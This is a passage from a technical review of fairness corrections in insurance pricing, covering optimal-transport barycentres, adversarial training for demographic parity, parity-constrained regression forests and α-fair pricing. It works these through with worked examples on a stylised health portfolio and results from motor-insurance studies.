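The example also shows an error in a partial version of the method. Xin and Huang propose transforming only the factors that a regulator considers illegitimate. They say this gives conditional demographic parity given the legitimate factors, as long as the transformed factors are independent of D. If age is the legitimate factor, residence is already independent of D and needs no change. But among the young, all the women live in the city and all the men in the country, so a price that uses residence separates the two groups completely. To achieve conditional parity, the insurer would have to transform residence separately within each age group.

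Lim and colleagues face the same difficulty in long-term insurance. They leave age at purchase unaltered because changing it raises its own fairness concerns. Their method gives parity when prices for the whole portfolio are calculated at one fixed age. Strictly, parity among the people who actually bought at that age also requires the insurer to match customers within each age.

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) handles factors one at a time, following a causal graph to preserve the links between them. If age affects mileage, for example, the method first transports age, then transports mileage among people of the corresponding age. Each step involves one factor and has an exact formula that also works for new customers, whereas a joint map between distributions that are not normal generally has to be recalculated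 for them. However, the insurer has to draw the graph.

Finding a joint map takes a lot of computation. Calculating it directly for 100,000 women and 100,000 men involves ten billion possible pairs, and the insurer also has to find the common distribution. In 2024, Lindholm and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for finding the closest independent factors in higher dimensions. Researchers have since made progress on computing barycentres, the common distributions needed here. *Provably convergent stochastic fixed-point algorithm for free-support Wasserstein barycenter* (2025), for instance, gives a method for continuous distributions with a proof that it converges.

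Lin and Ruszczyński's algorithm starts from a long list of candidate points, which for an insurer could be combinations of age, mileage and car value. It selects a fixed number of them, with equal weights, to minimize the average transport distance from the groups. Earlier methods had to solve a full transport problem for every group at every step. This one solves simpler problems that have exact formulas, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. It is also "federated", meaning that each group's data stay in their own database and the central computer receives only highly aggregated information. This would help insurers that cannot pool customer records for privacy reasons.

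Lin and Ruszczyński cite insurance as a motivation but tested the algorithm only on artificial mixtures of distributions, so its performance on a real portfolio is unknown. The algorithm also finds only the common distribution, so the insurer still needs a map from each group to that distribution and a rule for new customers.

### Does the method remove discrimination?

Xin and Huang say that transforming the factors generally avoids direct discrimination and reduces or removes indirect discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues agree that there is no proxy discrimination with respect to the transformed factors, because these are independent of D. But they argue that the prices discriminate directly on the factors' original scale.

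Lindholm and colleagues are right under the ordinary meaning of direct discrimination. In the health portfolio, a woman of 30 pays 40 and a man of 30 pays 30, although they differ only in sex. Xin and Huang's own results also support this. They leave the model that uses transformed factors out of their list of models that charge women and men with the same driver profile the same premium.

The prices also fail the test for proxy discrimination when we apply it to actual ages. The original and swapped health portfolios have the same expected claims for each age and sex, the same overall mix of ages and the same share of women. They differ only in how age and sex occur together, so they are the kind of pair the definition compares.

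| Customer aged 30 | Expected claim in both | Price, original portfolio | Price, swapped portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Man | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The woman pays 10 more than the man in the original portfolio and 10 less in the swapped one, although nothing about either person has changed. Lindholm and colleagues call this result paradoxical, since the insurer appears to solve proxy discrimination by introducing direct discrimination.

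The method can be defended on the grounds that two people with the same transformed age pay the same premium. This defence works only if transformed age is meaningful in itself, and a woman of 30 does not have the health of a typical 35-year-old just because the insurer's male customers are older. Lindholm and colleagues still consider the method a valuable option when the source of a gap between groups is itself troubling, as in the example of night-time driving and ethnicity.

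### Factors that should be read differently by group

Some factors do mean different things in different groups. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow life and health insurers to take sex into account when assessing certain other risk factors. Examples are the waist-to-hip ratio, a measure of obesity that differs between women and men, and a family history of breast cancer, which affects a woman's risk and a man's differently. Lindholm and colleagues use the waist-to-hip ratio to show that adjusting a factor for sex can make it more consistent.

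That does not justify the change transport makes. Suppose a man has the same health risk as a woman whose ratio is 0.10 lower. In one insurer's portfolio, women average 0.80 and men 0.95, with the same spread. A medical adjustment would subtract 0.10 from the men's ratios, lowering their average to 0.85, so the men would correctly appear less healthy on average than the women. Transport instead closes the whole gap of 0.15. If the groups are the same size, it moves a woman at 0.80 to 0.875 and a man at 0.90, who has the same health risk, to 0.825, so he appears healthier than she does.

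The medical adjustment is the same for every insurer because it depends on how the ratio affects health, whereas the transport map varies with each insurer's policyholders. Deriving the map from the whole market would remove this variation, but the map would still erase any real difference in obesity between women and men.

For many rating factors, there is no reason to interpret the same value differently for men and women. The European Commission accepts that motor insurers may price by engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a true risk factor in its own right. It does not accept pricing by a driver's height or weight. Transport adjusts both kinds of factor in the same way. If men's cars are generally more powerful, it assigns a man a smaller engine size than a woman who drives the identical car.

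## In-processing: training the pricing model against an adversary

Transport maps need each customer's sex at the time of the quote, whereas in-processing uses the protected attribute only while the insurer trains the model. The finished price depends on the rating factors alone, so customers with the same factors pay the same. Parity therefore has to come from training, and the best-known method is to train the pricing model against an adversary, a second model that learns to predict the protected attribute from the price.

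### The training problem

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained two models at once on tasks such as predicting a person's income bracket. In insurance, the first is the pricing model h, which turns rating factors X into a price h(X). The second is the adversary f, which predicts the protected attribute D from that price alone.

Each model has a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. For the price, L_Y could be the mean squared error. When D is sex, the adversary's loss L_D is usually the log loss, which is large when the adversary gives a low probability to the customer's actual sex. The training problem is

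min over h, max over f: L_Y(h(X), Y) − λ · L_D(f(h(X)), D)

The adversary appears only in the second term. Because of the minus sign, maximising over f makes the adversary's predictions as accurate as possible. The pricing model minimises its own loss minus λ times the adversary's, so its objective falls when prices are more accurate and when they make sex harder to predict.

Grari and colleagues train in short rounds. In each round the insurer

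1. draws a batch of policies and prices them with the current model,
2. changes the adversary's parameters in several small steps, so that it predicts D better from these prices,
3. holds the adversary fixed and changes the pricing model's parameters in one small step that lowers the combined objective.

Suppose the adversary has learned that low prices usually belong to women. Slightly raising a woman's low price would increase the adversary's loss, so the penalty pushes her price up while the claims data pull it towards her expected cost. Updating the pricing model changes the prices, so the adversary then has to adapt. It takes several training steps for each step of the pricing model because an outdated adversary could push prices in the wrong direction.

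With λ = 0, the adversary has no influence, so the insurer gets the unawareness price. When λ is very large, accuracy hardly counts, so a flat premium scores nearly as well on the training objective as any other parity price.

At the ideal end point of training, the price doesn't help even the best adversary predict a customer's group. In a portfolio that is half women, the adversary gives every customer a 50% probability of being a woman, whatever the price. Price and group are then independent, which is demographic parity. Grari and colleagues show that a pricing model solves the training problem if it reaches this point and also predicts claims as well as the rating factors allow. But a model can do both only if the unawareness price already satisfies parity, in which case that price needs no correction.

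In every other case, λ sets a compromise between accuracy and parity. With the log loss, a finite λ will usually leave some dependence on D. A small departure from parity improves accuracy roughly in proportion to its size but helps the adversary only in proportion to its square, so a small enough departure lowers the pricing model's overall loss.

### A parity price based on age alone

The health portfolio shows what such training could aim for. Its only rating factor is age, and men are older on average, so any price that rises steadily with age fails parity. But women are 35 on average and men 45, both five years from 40, and the two sexes have the same spread of ages. The distance between a customer's age and 40 therefore has the same distribution for women and men, so any price computed from it satisfies parity without using sex at the time of the quote.

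The most accurate price of this kind is the average expected claim of everyone at the same distance. At a distance of 10, customers are either 30 or 50, and their unawareness prices are 41.9 and 42.7. The portfolio has equal numbers of both ages, so they all pay about 42.3. For a distance u of up to 20 years the price is

35 + 10 / (1 + e^(−u/10))

and beyond 20 years it is 35.

| Ages | Unawareness prices | Distance-from-40 price |
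|---|---|---|
| 35 and 45 | 43.7 and 38.8 | 41.2 |
| 30 and 50 | 41.9 and 42.7 | 42.3 |
| 20 and 60 | 36.4 and 51.2 | 43.8 |
| 15 and 65 | 14.2 and 55.8 | 35.0 |

The price hardly varies, because averaging the two ages cancels most of the information age gives about cost. Its mean squared error, computed by numerical integration, is about 237, against 241 for a flat premium and 197 for the unawareness price. It also charges some customers less than others who have lower expected claims. For example, a 65-year-old woman with expected claims of 65 pays 35, while a 50-year-old woman with expected claims of 50 pays 42.3.

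Some disorder of this kind is unavoidable unless the unawareness price already satisfies parity or the rating factors reveal some people's group with certainty. Divol and Gaucher (2024) show in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that, otherwise, no price that satisfies parity without using D can keep everyone within each group in the order of their unawareness prices. Post-processing can keep the order because it uses the customer's sex.

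Divol and Gaucher also characterise the most accurate price that does not use D, for two groups and under conditions that an age-only portfolio does not meet. This price has no explicit formula, but it depends only on the unawareness price and the estimated probability that the customer belongs to each group. The model therefore still relies on an estimate of the customer's sex and uses it to cancel the link between price and sex, which Divol and Gaucher describe as indirect disparate treatment.

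A price based on distance from age 40 is easy to find but isn't the best choice. There are more women than men at every age below 40 and more men than women at every age above it, so parity requires each price to apply to as many extra women as extra men. Charging the same price at ages equally far from 40, such as 30 and 50, achieves this. So does pairing the youngest customers with those just over 40 and continuing upwards in order, which pairs 30 with about 55. The second pairing has an error of about 220, calculated by numerical integration. A flexible model trained against an adversary could find a price like this one, whereas a model that is linear in age could reach parity only with a flat premium.

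λ has no natural scale, so an insurer can't reuse a value chosen for another portfolio. In the example, moving from the unawareness price to the distance-from-40 price raises the squared error by about 40. An adversary that can only guess has a log loss of 0.69, and one given each customer's exact age would have a log loss of about 0.58. The adversary's loss can therefore rise by at most 0.11, so the objective favours the distance-from-40 price only if λ is above about 360. If the insurer recorded claims in hundreds instead of single units, this threshold would be 10,000 times smaller.

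### Adversaries for a continuous attribute

When D is a number such as age, the obvious adversary predicts it by minimising squared error. Its best prediction is the average age of people who pay a given price, so it does no better than guessing when

E(D | price) = E(D)

If D has two values, coded 0 and 1, its average is the probability that D is 1, so this condition is full parity. For a continuous attribute it is weaker. Suppose a quarter of customers are 20, half are 45 and a quarter are 70, and the insurer charges the 45-year-olds 300 and everyone else 500. The average age is 45 at both prices, so the adversary predicts 45 for everyone, as it would without the price. The penalty therefore does not steer the pricing model away from these prices, even though a price of 300 reveals that the customer is 45.

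Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, built an adversary that estimates maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can reach. It consists of two neural networks, one that transforms the price and one that transforms D. In each batch, the insurer rescales both outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of their product is a correlation. The adversary raises this correlation and the pricing model lowers it:

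min over h, max over f, g: L_Y(h(X), Y) + λ · E[ f(h(X)) · g(D) ]

In the example, g could turn each age into its distance from 45, which is 0 for everyone who pays 300 and 25 for everyone who pays 500. Price and transformed age are then perfectly correlated, so the penalty applies. Maximal correlation is zero only when price and attribute are independent, so if an adversary could search every transformation, reducing the correlation it finds to zero would guarantee demographic parity and not only equal averages.

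In the 2019 paper's invented household portfolio, the floor area of a home depends on the policyholder's age, but the two have no linear correlation. An ordinary network's prices followed a curve in age, which a standard correlation coefficient did not detect. Training against the new adversary flattened average prices to about €226 at almost every age and raised the mean squared error by about 10%. On 36,311 real motor policies, with the driver's age as the protected attribute, the estimated maximal correlation fell from 0.201 to 0.072 and the error rose from 0.945 to 0.971.

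### What the training does not guarantee

An adversary may score poorly only because it is weak. In the earlier example, both sexes pay 400 on average, but the price reveals everyone's sex. An adversary that uses only a straight-line effect of price still does no better than guessing, which is the ideal end point of training.

Neural adversaries are more flexible, but they still search only a limited set of functions. Their estimate therefore can't exceed the true maximal correlation in the data used to train them, and it may fall well short. The result also depends on the estimator. On the US crime data mentioned earlier, the 2019 paper's corrected model had an estimated correlation with ethnicity of 0.356 using the neural estimator, but 0.097 and 0.171 using two others. The correction also raised the mean squared error from 0.384 to 0.781.

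Estimates can be too high as well. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) found that models trained with the neural estimator often did slightly worse than those trained with alternatives, and suggested that this estimator overestimates the correlation. This is compatible with the limit above because a network fitted to a small batch also picks up chance patterns that don't exist in the whole population. The paper replaces the networks with polynomials, which give the same answer every time.

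*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) identifies two problems with maximal correlation itself:

- It can break down when the protected attribute takes many values. If every customer in a sample has a different exact age, some function of age reproduces every price in the sample, and the correlation is 1 even if price and age are unrelated.
- It ignores scale. If every woman pays 399 and every man 401, the maximal correlation is 1, just as it would be with prices of 200 and 600. The penalty therefore doesn't reward an insurer for shrinking the gap in money.

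Training can also be unstable. If the adversary has learned to predict that people with high prices are men, the pricing model may lower men's prices so far that low prices now indicate men. The adversary then reverses its rule, and the cycle can repeat. Updating the adversary several times per round makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Adversarial training also has no certificate like the finite-sample bound for post-processing. *FARE* (2022) reviewed adversarial methods that remove a protected attribute from a model's internal representation of the data. Some had no formal certificate, and others relied on one that nobody can compute exactly. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) says that theory only partially supports the efficient algorithms for parity without D.

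The lack of a certificate of parity matters less when the attribute has only a few groups, because the insurer can test the finished price on customers it kept out of the training data, without using an adversary. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men, each sex's measured distribution function of prices is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence for each. For a continuous attribute, the insurer has to divide customers into bands or go back to estimating a correlation.

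### Learning the car and area scores with the price

A motor insurer may have more than a hundred variables describing cars and areas, too many for a simple tariff, so it often builds the tariff in two stages. It first predicts claims from the policyholder's details and calculates the residuals, the part of the claims this model misses. It then predicts the residuals from the car data and, separately, from the area data, which gives each customer a car score and an area score. The final model uses the policyholder's details and the two scores.

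The simplest correction is to apply the adversary to the final model. In their 2022 paper, Grari and colleagues argue that this loses information, because the model's input scores are already fixed. If the car score is closely related to sex, the final model can satisfy parity only by giving the score little weight, which discards information about risk.

The earlier example with the price X₁ − X₂/9 shows how much accuracy an insurer can lose. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both describe the car. Only X₁ affects the expected claim, so the first stage uses it as the score and drops X₂. With no other factors, the final model can only scale X₁, and only a scale of zero satisfies parity, so the premium is flat. A model that still has both variables can subtract X₂/9 and keep almost all the accuracy.

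Grari and colleagues train all parts of the pricing model together. One network turns the car data into a score, a second does the same for the area data, and the final model combines the scores with the policyholder's details. The adversary's penalty changes all three, so the networks can remove the part of a score that reveals sex and keep the part that predicts claims.

They tested this on 100,000 third-party motor policies from a 2015 pricing game run by the French Institute of Actuaries. The protected attribute was the policyholder's sex, and the model predicted whether each customer would make a claim. They compared two-stage and joint models, each with three penalties: ordinary correlation, a simple adversary and the maximal-correlation adversary. They repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data.

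The joint models were more accurate than the two-stage models at every level of fairness, and the one with the maximal-correlation adversary did best overall. At that model's fairest setting, the lower of the two sexes' rates of predicted claims was 97.5% of the higher one. With λ = 1.1, the average gap between each group's mean predicted probability and the overall mean fell from 0.146% to 0.017%.

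These figures are weaker evidence of parity than they look because both compare averages or rates, not whole distributions. The paper does also plot the distributions for women and men, which become more alike as λ rises. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because 87.7% of the policies had no claim, so a model that always predicted no claim would be 87.7% accurate.

Predicting the cost of claims was harder. On data from a 2017 pricing game, the two-stage model with the maximal-correlation adversary scored −40 or worse on a measure of explained deviance at the highest λ. The joint model stayed close to zero or above. A flat premium scores zero on the usual version of this measure, so at high λ the joint model may have been little better than charging everyone the same.

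In another test, Grari and colleagues protected the longitude and latitude of the customer's home. Raising λ smoothed predictions across France, and in one area the average predicted probability of a claim fell from more than 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.6. An insurer without data on ethnicity might use this method to limit the use of location as a proxy for ethnicity, but it also removes regional differences in risk that have nothing to do with ethnicity.

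Later papers apply the penalty at other points in the pricing process. *OptiGrad* (2024) applies maximal correlation to the final commercial premium instead of the pure premium. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025), which is not about insurance, gives the adversary the model's internal representation of each customer instead of the price.

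Lim and colleagues apply these methods to long-term insurance, where the premium depends on several rates, such as the rates of becoming disabled and of dying. They estimate each rate with a separate regression and apply a fairness method to each one. But if an insurer trains a separate adversary for each rate, the premium can still depend on D, just as it can when the insurer post-processes the number and size of claims separately.

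Boonen and colleagues use a network without an adversary. Its shared lower part feeds two outputs, one for the actual world and one for a world in which the customer's sex is different. The network aims at counterfactual fairness, which compares a customer's price with the price the same person would have paid as a member of the other sex, so it doesn't guarantee demographic parity.

### Trees that keep the groups balanced

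In *DPTree and DPForest*, Simon, Denuit and Trufin (2025) achieve demographic parity during training without an adversary. A regression tree repeatedly splits customers into two groups, for example those aged up to 30 and those over 30, and sets each customer's premium to the average claim in their final group. The usual algorithm picks the split that most improves accuracy, but Simon and colleagues allow only splits that keep the share of men in both new groups the same as in the whole portfolio.

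If every final group has the same share of men as the whole portfolio, a group with a tenth of all customers has a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women. Men and women are then spread over the prices in the same proportions, which is demographic parity. The proof is exact for the training data and needs no λ or estimate of correlation.

The rule can be very restrictive. In the health portfolio, any age cutoff puts a larger share of the women than of the men below it, so the tree can't make its first split and charges everyone 41.25. The group aged 30 to 50 is balanced, but a tree needs two splits to isolate it, and the first would break the rule. An actuary could add distance from age 40 as a rating factor, which would let the tree isolate this group with one split.

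Simon and colleagues therefore allow a margin. With a relative margin of 5% and a portfolio that is 60% men, each group may have between 57% and 63% men. Even with this margin, no split by age in the health portfolio is allowed.

They also average many such trees into a forest, which makes predictions more stable, but the proof doesn't apply to the forest. In the earlier portfolio, the young women and older men live in the city, and the older women and young men in the country. One tree could charge the young 300 and older customers 100, and another could charge 300 in the city and 100 in the country. Each tree satisfies parity, but their average violates it by charging young women 300, older women 100 and all men 200. A single tree would avoid this, because after splitting by age it couldn't split by residence.

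Simon and colleagues tested forests of 1,000 trees on 234,178 Belgian motor policies, predicting claim counts from 14 rating factors. The table shows how much accuracy each method loses, as a share of the ordinary forest's improvement over a flat premium. The last column is a scaled Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and a value above 1.358 rejects parity at the 5% level.

| Method | Accuracy lost | Test statistic |
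|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest without sex | 0% | 7.09 |
| Discrimination-free price | −5.7% | 6.43 |
| Wasserstein barycentre | 2.2% | 2.21 |
| Parity forest, 5% margin | 16.1% | 1.06 |
| Parity forest, 1% margin | 39.5% | 1.74 |

Only the forests with margins of 4% and 5% passed the test. Simon and colleagues attribute the failures at stricter margins to the different tree settings chosen for each margin, though averaging the trees may also have contributed. They chose the margin using the same 20% of policies on which they report the result, so the forests that passed would probably do somewhat worse on new policies.

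The sample is large enough for the test to detect small gaps. If about half the policyholders are men, the statistics correspond to a largest gap between the sexes' distribution functions of about 7 percentage points for the ordinary forest, 2 for the barycentre and 1 for the parity forest with the 5% margin. Compared with the barycentre, this parity forest loses a further 14% of the ordinary forest's advantage over a flat premium, but the insurer doesn't need to know the customer's sex when it quotes.

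## What each method promises the person who pays

Demographic parity requires the same share of women as of men to pay each amount. It doesn't determine which women and which men pay which amount, so two pricing methods can both satisfy it and charge the same customer very different premiums.

### Four policyholders under six prices

The table lists each price for four people from the health portfolio. The prices in the last three columns satisfy parity. "Age-only parity" is the price based on a customer's distance from age 40.

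| Policyholder | Best estimate | Unawareness | Discrimination-free | Transformed age | Barycentre | Age-only parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 30 | 50 | 41.9 | 35 | 40 | 43.1 | 42.3 |
| Woman, 50 | 50 | 42.7 | 45 | 50 | 43.1 | 42.3 |
| Woman, 45 | 45 | 38.8 | 40 | 45 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| Man, 45 | 35 | 38.8 | 40 | 45 | 42.0 | 41.2 |

The row for the 45-year-old woman works out as follows:

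- Her best estimate is 45, and that of a man her age is 35.
- Women make up 37.8% of the 45-year-olds, so the unawareness price is 0.378 × 45 + 0.622 × 35 = 38.8.
- Women make up half of the whole portfolio, so the discrimination-free price is (45 + 35)/2 = 40.
- Her transformed age is 50, the same as that of a man of 55. Each has an expected claim of 45, so both pay 45.
- About 31% of women have a best estimate no higher than hers. The man at that rank is 40 years old and has a best estimate of 30, so the barycentre price is (45 + 30)/2 = 37.5.
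- She is five years from 40, like the 35-year-olds. Their unawareness price is 43.7 and hers is 38.8, so they all pay the average, 41.2.

Under the barycentre, she pays 4.5 less than a man of the same age, although her expected claim is 10 higher. He pays more because the insurer ranks each of them within their own sex. He is exactly in the middle of the men, while she is in the third of women with the lowest expected claims, because many of the others are of an age to have pregnancy costs.

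The three parity prices also differ for individuals. The 45-year-old woman pays 45, 37.5 or 41.2 depending on the method, a spread of nearly a fifth of her premium. She would prefer the barycentre, the 30-year-old woman would prefer transformed age, and the man would prefer the age-only price. A regulator who compares only the premium distributions of women and men would pass all three.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, found the same thing in yes-or-no decisions. On each of five datasets, they trained several models to similar accuracy and similar fairness, then listed the people whose decision each model had changed. Of the people affected by at least one method, fewer than 9% were affected by every method. This measure is strict because it can only fall as more methods are added.

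In a test of a single method, researchers trained an adversarial model ten times on data about criminal reoffending. Each run changed about 16.5% of the decisions on average, but only 1.5% of people had their decision changed in all ten. The effect on insurance customers would probably be milder, because a premium can move by a few euros while a yes-or-no decision has to flip. Still, an insurer that retrains its model every year could change some customers' premiums without being able to give them a reason.

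### Same factors, similar risks, same order

The next table gives the individual guarantees for the health portfolio, alongside parity itself.

| Property | Unawareness | Discrimination-free | Transformed age | Barycentre | Age-only parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men of the same age pay the same | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Within each sex, a higher expected claim never means a lower price | No | No | No | Yes | No |
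| The price jumps only at ages where expected claims jump | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Parity between all women and all men | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parity between women and men aged 20 to 40 | No | No | No | No | No |

The first row depends only on whether the insurer uses sex when it quotes, so the answers are the same in any portfolio.

Only the barycentre price keeps people of the same sex in order of expected claims. The discrimination-free and transformed-age prices both charge the woman of 30 less than the woman of 45, although the younger woman's expected claim is higher. The unawareness price gets other pairs out of order. A woman of 39 with an expected claim of 59 pays 44.7, while a woman of 57 with an expected claim of 57 pays 48.5. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the correction. The discrimination-free price breaks the order because it is meant to share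 pregnancy costs with men of the same age. The transformed-age price breaks it to make the distributions for men and women match, and few customers would accept that as a reason.

Whether similar people pay similar prices depends on what counts as similar. Lim and colleagues note that most actuarial work proposes intuitive measures instead of a suitable distance between customers. If similar means having the same rating factors, any price that ignores sex treats women and men of the same age alike. Boonen and colleagues suggest that an insurer could instead compare customers by expected claims. By that measure, the best-estimate price is perfectly fair, even though it discriminates directly. The barycentre does badly across the sexes, because a woman of 30 and a man of 60 both have expected claims of 50, but she pays 43.1 and he pays 54.2.

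The third row of the table concerns small changes in age. Women's expected claims jump at 20 and again just after 40, and the unawareness and discrimination-free prices jump at those ages only. The parity methods pass the jumps on to people whose own costs haven't changed:

- Transformed age, like the barycentre, raises a man's premium by 10 on his thirtieth birthday.
- Under the age-only price, everyone's premium falls from 43.8 to 35 just after they turn 60.

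The barycentre can also magnify a real change in expected claims. Between the ages of 40 and 41, a woman's expected claim falls by 19, but her premium falls by 28.

Boonen and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity on two motor portfolios. For each customer they found the most similar other customer, ignoring sex, and divided the difference in premium by the distance between the two customers. They took the 95th percentile of these ratios. Prices from smooth regression models did better than prices from boosted trees, which change in steps. The unawareness price did particularly badly with trees, which they attribute to the trees inferring sex from many small splits. The barycentre and the discrimination-free price scored about the same, so an insurer could lose more smoothness by switching to trees than by choosing one of these two corrections over the other.

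### Parity for women, but not for young women

None of the three parity prices guarantees parity within a subgroup. The averages below, calculated by numerical integration, compare women and men above and below 40 under each price.

| Subgroup | Expected claim | Transformed age | Barycentre | Age-only parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 20 to 40 | 51 | 41 | 45 | 42 |
| Men aged 20 to 40 | 24 | 32 | 31 | 41 |
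| Women over 40 | 46 | 46 | 39 | 41 |
| Men over 40 | 40 | 46 | 46 | 41 |

Under the barycentre, younger women pay 14 more than younger men, and older women pay 7 less than older men. These gaps offset each other given each sex's mix of ages, so the overall distribution of premiums is the same for women and men. Older women have higher expected claims than older men, so the correction reverses the difference between them.

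On average, the barycentre gives younger women a discount of about 6 and older women about 7, whereas the transformed-age price gives younger women about 10 and older women nothing. Under the age-only price, younger men pay 17 more than they cost to insure.

A correction can work against the subgroup that seems to need it most. On 100,000 French motor policies, Boonen and colleagues found that young women, who were low risks, paid more than their best estimate under four corrections, including the barycentre and the discrimination-free price, while young men paid less. The portfolio included many older women with higher costs, who raised the average for women, and young women paid part of those costs. In a second, smaller French portfolio, only the method that replaces rating factors with residuals clearly moved money from young women to young men. The direction of the transfer depends on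 the portfolio, so an insurer has to check it for each one.

*A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* gives single mothers as an example of a group that can do badly under a model that looks fair by sex. Once an insurer has identified such a group, it can add the group to the correction. *On the Fairness ROAD* (2023) addresses subgroups that nobody has named. It combines adversarial training with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of the data so that small groups can't be ignored. The method still needs the protected attribute during training.

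Requiring parity in every subgroup makes premiums less accurate, though. If the health insurer wanted parity among customers of each exact age as well as overall, it would have to charge women and men of the same age the same amount. Its prices would then be like those in the age-only column, which are barely more accurate than a flat premium.

### Measuring the effect on one policyholder

An insurer that can't guarantee everything can still calculate what each customer gains or loses. Lindholm and colleagues measure this by subtracting from the customer's price a benchmark price that is free of the problem in question. For demographic disparity, the benchmark is the barycentre of the insurer's own prices. Under the unawareness price, the measure is −0.6 for the woman of 45 and +0.5 for the man, so she pays slightly less than the benchmark and he pays slightly more. If one group's prices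 are higher than the other's at every rank, the measure is never negative for anyone in the higher-priced group. An insurer that doesn't know a customer's sex can average the two figures, weighted by the probability of each sex at that age.

For proxy discrimination, they look for the closest price of the form

c + Σ_d v_d · μ(x, d)

where c is a fixed amount, and the weights v_d are the same for every customer, cannot be negative and add up to at most one. This form covers the discrimination-free price, a flat premium and any mixture of the two. The customer's measure is the gap between the actual price and the closest such price.

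In the health portfolio, the price closest to the unawareness price is about 0.65 times the women's best estimate plus 0.09 times the men's, plus a fixed amount. At age 30, it is 1.1 below the unawareness price, while the discrimination-free price with portfolio shares is 6.9 below. So a 30-year-old man could be told that proxy discrimination costs him about 1 or about 7, depending on which of these two prices is the benchmark.

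Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The smaller one is the distance to the nearest price that applies the same weights to everyone, and those weights can be chosen to resemble what the insurer already does. Lindholm and colleagues concede that this benchmark could not be used as a corrected price, because its weights depend on how age and sex occur together in the portfolio. The man is probably more interested in the larger figure, since he would not have agreed to weights that count him mostly as a woman.

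The larger figure is the proxy vulnerability from *A scalable toolbox*. The paper also defines a "parity cost", which is the barycentre price minus the best estimate. In the first table, the parity cost is −6.9 for the women aged 30 and 50, −7.5 for the woman aged 45 and +7.0 for the man.

The paper applies these measures to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with a low credit score as the protected attribute. A decision tree sorts customers into segments by proxy vulnerability. Most customers would gain a little from a model that leaves out the credit score. The worst-affected segment, 1.6% of the portfolio, consists of drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. Their median overcharge was $70, against average losses of $540. The average overcharge across the whole portfolio is close to zero, so it doesn't show what happens to this segment.

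| Average premium | Worst-affected segment | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $538 | $191 |
| Unawareness | $536 | $191 |
| Discrimination-free | $468 | $191 |
| Barycentre | $427 | $191 |

The unawareness price in this segment is almost the same as the best estimate, because about four in five of these drivers have a low credit score and the model can infer this from its other inputs.

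The same paper averages the barycentre price over the two credit groups so that customers with the same factors pay the same price, which the barycentre price alone does not guarantee. In the health portfolio, this would charge every 45-year-old about 40.3. The averaging undoes most of the progress towards parity. The Wasserstein distance between the credit groups' premiums was $0.9 for the barycentre price but $49.8 after averaging, almost the same as the $49.9 for the discrimination-free price. The distance for the unawareness price was $62.7.

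All these individual figures depend on the accuracy of the model that produces the best estimates. Lindholm and colleagues consider the proxy measure more sensitive to errors in that model than the disparity measure, which needs only prices and group memberships. They suggest that an auditor could fit several plausible models and choose the benchmark price that does best in the worst case.

### Limiting the difference directly

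An insurer can start by limiting how far individual prices may differ, instead of correcting groups and then checking individuals. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) requires that, among people who share the same rating factors, the lowest price be at least α times the highest. With α = 0.8, a man and a woman of the same age could pay 80 and 100 but not 70 and 100. The premiums from each such set of customers must also cover their expected claims. The insurer minimises the mean squared error subject to both conditions.

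In the health portfolio, the best estimates at age 30 are 50 for women and 20 for men, a ratio of 0.4. With α = 0.8, women of 30 pay 45.2 and men pay 36.2. At age 45, women pay 44.4 and men pay 35.5, whereas the barycentre charges men more than women. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among people with the same factors, a riskier group never pays less than a safer one, and every price lies between the lowest and the highest best estimate.

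But the 30-year-olds now pay 42.8 on average and cost 41.9. Algebra shows that, with two groups, such a surplus arises wherever the limit changes the prices, except at α = 1. Both groups can end up paying more than they would under a single price. Suppose that 90% of the customers with certain rating factors have an expected claim of 10 and 10% have an expected claim of 40. A single price of 13 covers the cost. With α = 0.8, the method charges the safer group 13.3 and the riskier group 16.6. It does so because it minimises squared error, and moving closer to the riskier group's 40 reduces that error by more than the small overcharge to everyone else increases it.

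Zhang and colleagues present the positive margin as an advantage over the discrimination-free price, which fell short of expected claims in their simulations. But an insurer can remove that shortfall with a small correction, and customers pay the margin. They also report much smaller errors than for the discrimination-free price when α is low, but a low α lets the insurer charge by sex almost freely. In their main simulation, with α = 0.99, the errors were similar, at 12,798 and 13,082.

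The rule puts no limit on differences between people with different rating factors. At α = 1 it therefore gives the unawareness price, which includes proxy discrimination. The rule isn't designed to produce demographic parity at any value of α.

Counterfactual fairness instead requires that a person would have paid the same premium in another group. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's recorded factors depend on both the protected attribute and a hidden characteristic independent of it. Their example of a hidden characteristic is a student's ability, and for a motor insurer it might be how carefully someone drives. They prove that under this model, a prediction is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity among people with the same hidden value.

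The most accurate such price is a barycentre within each level of the hidden characteristic. The insurer works out each customer's level from their factors and group, then matches people by rank as in ordinary post-processing, but only among those at the same level.

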